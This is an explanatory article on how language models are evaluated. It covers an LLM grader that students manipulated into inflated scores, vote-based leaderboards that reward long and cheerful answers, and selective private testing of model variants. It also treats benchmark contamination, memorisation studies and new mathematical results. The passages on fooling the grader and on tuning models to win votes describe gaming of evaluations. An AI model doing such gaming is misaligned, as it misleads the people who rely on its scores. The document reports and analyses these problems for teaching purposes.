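The grader also made many mistakes. About 51% of the students had seen it fail to follow the required format, so the program couldn't extract a score. About 22% had received scores they thought too low, for instance on Tang poems, whose rhythm and form the model sometimes misjudged, and 12% had received scores they thought too high. Around 150 students complained that the same work could get different scores, and one compared it to "spinning a slot machine". Students had 80 tries and only the best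 one counted, so they could raise their score by resubmitting the same work.

Forty-seven percent of students admitted to trying to trick the grader into giving a high score. One submission received 94 on a ten-point scale in all 20 test runs. The teaching team later asked GPT-4 to look for manipulation in one assignment, and it flagged about 44% of the students, the same share that had admitted to it. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 flagged the right students. The team left the scores unchanged because it hadn't told the students about this check.

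### Strength or presentation?

Lee returned to human voters in National Taiwan University's slides of May 2025. He shows how Chatbot Arena calculates ratings from the results of its comparisons, then adds "factors other than the model's strength" (模型實力以外的因素) to the calculation.

The addition is called style control, and the site introduced it in August 2024. Visitors had been asking why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, dealt with this much as Dubois and colleagues had dealt with length in AlpacaEval:

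P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + effect of style differences)

The style differences are in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. The researchers divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so a 20-token gap hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but does between answers of 20 and 40.

Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, but A's answers are usually twice as long and voters choose the longer answer 58% of the time. The original method would put A about 56 points ahead. The new method can attribute this lead to length because the difference in length varies between comparisons, and other models' long answers also win extra votes. It then gives A and B the same strength.

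On the real votes, length had by far the largest effect of the four. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models after the correction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. So people are biased towards long answers, as the judges in MT-Bench are, and AlpacaEval's closer match with Chatbot Arena is partly a match with voters who share this bias.

One of Lee's last slides covers sentiment control, which also adjusts Arena's ranking for emoji and tone. Arena had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the models' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral replies lost to every tone except "negative". Very negative replies did surprisingly well, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. After this adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama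 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

Both corrections can go too far. An answer may be long because it contains the reasoning that makes it right, and Li and colleagues accept that their method can't fully separate length from reasoning. Regression also can't determine whether presentation should count. A clear list can make an answer more useful, but an emoji usually doesn't.

### Goodhart's law

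The 2025 deck ends with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Its place after style and sentiment control suggests that Lee was thinking of ratings based on votes. If voters like long, cheerful answers, a company that wants a high rating can train its model to produce them, and the rating will then rise faster than the model improves.

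A more recent example is from April 2025, when Meta advertised the Chatbot Arena rating of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators, who said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". According to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, the experimental version ranked second and the version Meta released ranked 32nd.

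Later that month, Singh and colleagues published a much broader criticism. Many of them work at Cohere, a company whose models compete in the ranking. They found that some companies were privately testing many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publishing only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

This raises scores even if all the versions are equally good, because every rating contains some random error. If the ratings of 27 identical models scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. Lee's students benefited from the same effect when they handed in the best of 80 scores.

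To try this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models scoring in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097. The researchers also objected to how the site shared its data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. In their experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%.

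Arena's operators disputed most of this. They pointed out that a policy they had published in March 2024 let any company test unreleased models. They also noted that Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge, so the training result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The two ratings of the identical model were within each other's margin of error. The operators rejected the paper's simulation, in which private testing added 50 to 100 points, because it used an arbitrary amount of scatter. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in after release.

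The operators are right that new votes remove this kind of luck, and more of them would presumably have closed the gap between the two identical models. But new votes don't remove a version's advantage if it really is better at winning votes, as the larger Cohere model may have been and Meta's experimental Llama 4 clearly was. The operators see choosing such a version as the site helping companies find their best model, while their critics see it as fitting models to the taste of Chatbot Arena's visitors. Which description is fairer depends on how well that taste matches what other users need, which the votes don't measure.

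The site dropped "Chatbot" from its name some time ago and has been called Arena since January 2026. It reported more than 5 million monthly users that month, and it earns money by selling evaluations to companies, including those whose models it ranks. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out its rules, which were last updated in April 2026 and address some of the criticism. Arena now has a public list of retired models, and a model that was tested privately keeps a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release. But companies may still test several versions in private, and they don't have to publish the scores of the ones they drop.

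## Does a high score show ability, or has the model seen the test?

The last ability in National Taiwan University's 2024 slides is theory of mind. Lee introduces it with *Kaguya-sama: Love Is War*, a Japanese comedy about two students who each try to trick the other into confessing their love first. He then gives GPT-3.5 the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists have used with young children since the 1980s.

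Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move it. A child who answers "the box" has said where the marble is and ignored what Sally believes.

Lee remarks next to the question that he copied it from the web, and wonders whether the model had already seen it (會不會語言模型早就看過了). Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. The Sally–Anne test is an especially bad case because textbooks and articles have repeated the story and its answer for decades. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to stories of this kind. In one, a transparent bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn. GPT-3.5 still predicted that a person looking at the bag would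 believe it contained chocolate.

Lee next presents *FANToM*, a test with new stories. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) had a language model generate 256 conversations in which people leave and come back, and hired people to check them. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others about her golden retriever. The tested model reads the whole conversation and has to say what breed Kailey thinks the dog is. The right answer is that she doesn't know. The researchers made the wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the right ones, so a model that only repeats the relevant line will fail.

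They also asked about each fact in several ways, such as who knows the breed and whether David knows it. These are the percentages of question sets with every answer right:

| Who answered | All answers right |
|---|---|
| People | 87.5 |
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on other FANToM conversations | 53.7 |
| GPT-4, thinking step by step | 26.6 |
| ChatGPT, thinking step by step | 3.7 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The people were computer science students who answered only 32 sets and weren't asked the yes-or-no questions, which gave the models more chances to make a mistake. GPT-4 did much better on single questions. But if a model answers that Kailey doesn't know the breed and then lists her among the people who do, it isn't keeping track of her beliefs reliably.

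These models are now out of date. Ten days after Lee's lecture, Strachan and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that GPT-4 did as well as people on newly written false-belief stories, though it was worse at recognising tactless remarks. Memorised answers can't explain its score on the new stories. FANToM has been public since 2023, so Lee's question would apply again to a high score on it today.

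### Practising on past papers

Lee then tells his students not to fully trust benchmark results (不要盡信 Benchmark 的結果), for two reasons. The first is that a developer can secretly collect practice questions that resemble the benchmark.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested how much this could help. They used a strong language model to reword the questions of MMLU (the multiple-choice test described earlier), GSM8K (primary-school maths problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), keeping the meaning. They then trained small models on the reworded copies and tested them on the original questions.

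| Model and benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B on MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama 2 13B on GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B on HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% |

These scores put two small models level with GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Training on even a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions raised Llama 2 13B's score to 80.9%. The MMLU models were trained on the copies 16 times, which is hard to do by accident, so the experiment is evidence of how far a score can be inflated, but not of what any company has done.

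Developers usually look for contamination by matching words. OpenAI's check for GPT-3, for example, looked for runs of 13 words that a test question shared with the training data. Such a check can miss reworded questions. One GSM8K problem is about Janet, who eats some of her ducks' eggs, bakes with some and sells the rest. In a reworded copy, the ducks "produce" eggs instead of laying them and Janet "consumes" three instead of eating them. The numbers and solution are the same, but the two versions never share more than four words in a row. Matching can also raise false alarms. It flagged two different algebra questions because both had the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

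A second method turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists. It catches many rewordings, but the tester has to set a threshold for similarity, and the right one differs between subjects. Questions on abstract algebra all produce similar lists, while those on sociology don't.

The detector that Yang and colleagues propose combines this search with a judge:

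1. For each test question, a program finds the few training texts closest to it in meaning.
2. GPT-4 reads the question with each of these texts and decides whether one is a rewording of the other.

The researchers tested the detector on pairs of MMLU questions, half of them rewordings and half random. On a scale where 1 means no mistakes, it scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on reworded and translated questions. Checking for matching runs of ten words scored 0.

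When the researchers ran the detector on real training data, they found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that an OpenAI model had generated. This can happen without anyone secretly collecting the problems, because a model trained on a benchmark can reproduce its problems when someone asks for exercises, and another developer can then train a model on them. For MMLU, the detector flagged only about 0.5% of the questions in the two datasets they checked.

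It is also hard to tell practice from contamination. GSM8K's training set has a problem about Diane's age that differs from a test problem about Emil's only in the names and numbers. A student who practises on the first and then solves the second has learned something, though perhaps only how to solve that type of problem.

In his October 2025 lecture, which he recaps in National Taiwan University's slides for the following lecture, Lee still marks outputs against an answer key, but he now treats the model as a function. He describes training as a search among many possible functions for the one that scores best. If the search used the same questions as the test, a high score confirms that the search worked, but the tester still doesn't know how the function will handle other inputs.

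The detector is seriously limited because it needs the training data, which most companies don't publish. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend fresh exams that are used once, like programming contests.

### Datasets from before and after

Lee's second reason for caution is that a model may already have been trained on the benchmark's data. Without access to the training data, one can still check this by comparing dates. A model whose training data ends in 2021 can't have been trained on a dataset released in 2023.

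Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, compared 12 models on 16 datasets in this way. The models ranged from early versions of GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA, and the tasks all involved sorting texts into categories. In 136 of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was released before the model's training data ended, and in the other 56 it was released after. The researchers compared each score with that of a program that always gives the most common label. Models were far more likely to beat this baseline on the older datasets.

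They also asked the models to produce training examples for each task, and took success as evidence that a model had seen such examples. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the 51 combinations that had a newer dataset and no sign of contamination.

Li and Flanigan tested whether the difference arose because the newer datasets were harder. They trained a smaller model separately on each task and found that its accuracy didn't depend on the dataset's age. The difference could also arise because the oldest models have the most datasets that count as newer, so the group of 56 contains a larger share of weak models. They partly addressed this by comparing older and newer datasets within each model, and the difference remained.

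The figure of 1 in 51 is weaker evidence than it looks. The examples didn't have to match anything in the real dataset, and a capable model might well invent a headline and label its tone without having seen the task before. Excluding every case in which a model could do this would then exclude many in which it was good at the task. Comparing dates also misses some contamination. Testing a company's model on an unpublished dataset may give the company the questions, and Li and Flanigan suspect that this happened with one set of texts about monetary policy.

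The study gives good reason to distrust these models' older scores, but it doesn't establish how many points contamination added. It found that models barely beat the baseline on new tasks, but those models are now several generations old.

### Oliver's kiwis

A year after the first lecture, in National Taiwan University slides from May 2025, Lee asked more generally how many answers may come from "memory" (有多少答案可能是「記憶」出來的). His first example changes the details of a familiar problem.

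Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole number of people. A program then filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 versions of the 100-question test. Someone who can solve the original should be able to solve the others.

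The researchers tested 25 models and reported three main results:

- Scores varied between versions. The gap between the best and worst version was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and around 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.
- For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range. Changing only the names made little difference to the average, but changing the numbers lowered it.
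- Adding an irrelevant remark did the most damage. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's were a bit small. He has 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On such questions Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the second result. They conclude more broadly that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

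Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, objected that this kind of conclusion needs more careful statistics. The variation between versions is a good example. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score on 100 problems is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points.

Over 50 such tests, we would expect the best and worst scores to differ by about 18 points. The gap would be smaller if some problems were reliably easy and others reliably hard, but a gap of 12 or 15 points is not by itself evidence of memorisation, because it shows only that the model makes mistakes.

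The result for 21 of 25 models is harder to dismiss, but all 25 answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have slightly easier numbers than the new versions, nearly every model would do better on them, whether or not it had seen them. This is less likely because the researchers kept the new numbers close to the old range and checked that the models could handle the arithmetic, but it is still possible. The drop was also negligible for GPT-4o, the strongest general model of the time.

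The kiwi problem tests whether a model can ignore an irrelevant number, which is a separate issue from contamination. A model that had memorised the answer to the original would have no reason to subtract five. A model that does subtract five may have learned that every number in a school problem matters, which is usually true, and many pupils would make the same mistake. It is still a real weakness in a model that people use for messy, real-life questions.

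The same goes for Lee's second example, *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, which researchers at Google DeepMind and Stanford published in 2024. They gave models logic problems with the premises either shuffled or in the order a proof would use them. Shuffling didn't change the correct answer, but it could lower accuracy by more than 30%. On a set of 220 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from about 94% to 85% when the sentences were reordered. Shuffled premises are harder for people too, because they have to keep going back to earlier sentences.

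*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a new test of 2026 models, points out that people still often cite the *GSM-Symbolic* results, although every model in the original paper dates from 2024 or earlier. Changing the numbers in a problem may lower scores more in languages other than English. The *Kosei Uemura* profile at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, describes a version of the experiment in nine languages, in which scores fell sharply in many of the languages with little training data when the digits changed.

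### Puzzles made to resist memory

Lee's third example in 2025 is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling in each closed shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, and each has its own rule. ARC Prize keeps the puzzles used for official scores off the web.

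This makes it much harder to succeed from memory, and for years language models did badly. GPT-4o scored about 5%, so it was a surprise when an early version of o3 scored 88% in December 2024. However, OpenAI had trained that version on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. A model can learn the format and the common kinds of rules from these puzzles, though not the hidden answers. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53% on a medium setting.

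ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Leading models first scored in the low single digits, but by February 2026 a version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%.

Even here, the models had some help from their training data. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 referred to the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name. It must have seen many puzzles of this type. It still had to find the rule for each hidden puzzle, so it was more like a student who has practised on past papers than one who has seen the exam in advance.

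### Bugs, olympiads and the Riemann hypothesis

Contamination still occurs. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular maths benchmark. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, but never did so for problems published after its release. This is much stronger evidence of contamination than a difference in scores, because mathematical ability doesn't help a model guess the exact wording of a question.

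In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, and companies had used it for well over a year to advertise their models' programming skills. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original programmers' fix, or specific details of the problem text, for some of the tasks, which inflated the scores. OpenAI also found that many of the tasks models still failed had faulty tests, which lowered the scores by rejecting correct solutions.

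However, models have also done well on questions they could not have seen before. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, had people write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models did up to 8% worse on these than on the originals, which suggests that they had partly learned the test. The strongest models did about equally well on both.

Mathematical olympiads set new problems every year. Researchers tested models on the 2025 US olympiad within hours of its release. The best model got about 25% of the marks for its proofs and most got less than 5%, although the same models had excelled at contests that ask only for a final number. That July, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

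An olympiad problem is new to the contestants, but its author knows the solution. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had no known solution. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

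Many mathematicians already believed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so a model asked only for "true" or "false" could have given the right answer years ago. The achievement is the proof, which no model could have copied from its training data because it didn't exist. Lean also removes the problem of marking, since it can check a proof without a reference proof. But Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, so the result isn't the model's alone in the way a test score is. It also doesn't make old benchmark scores more trustworthy, because a model can be capable of new mathematics and still have memorised half the questions on a particular test.
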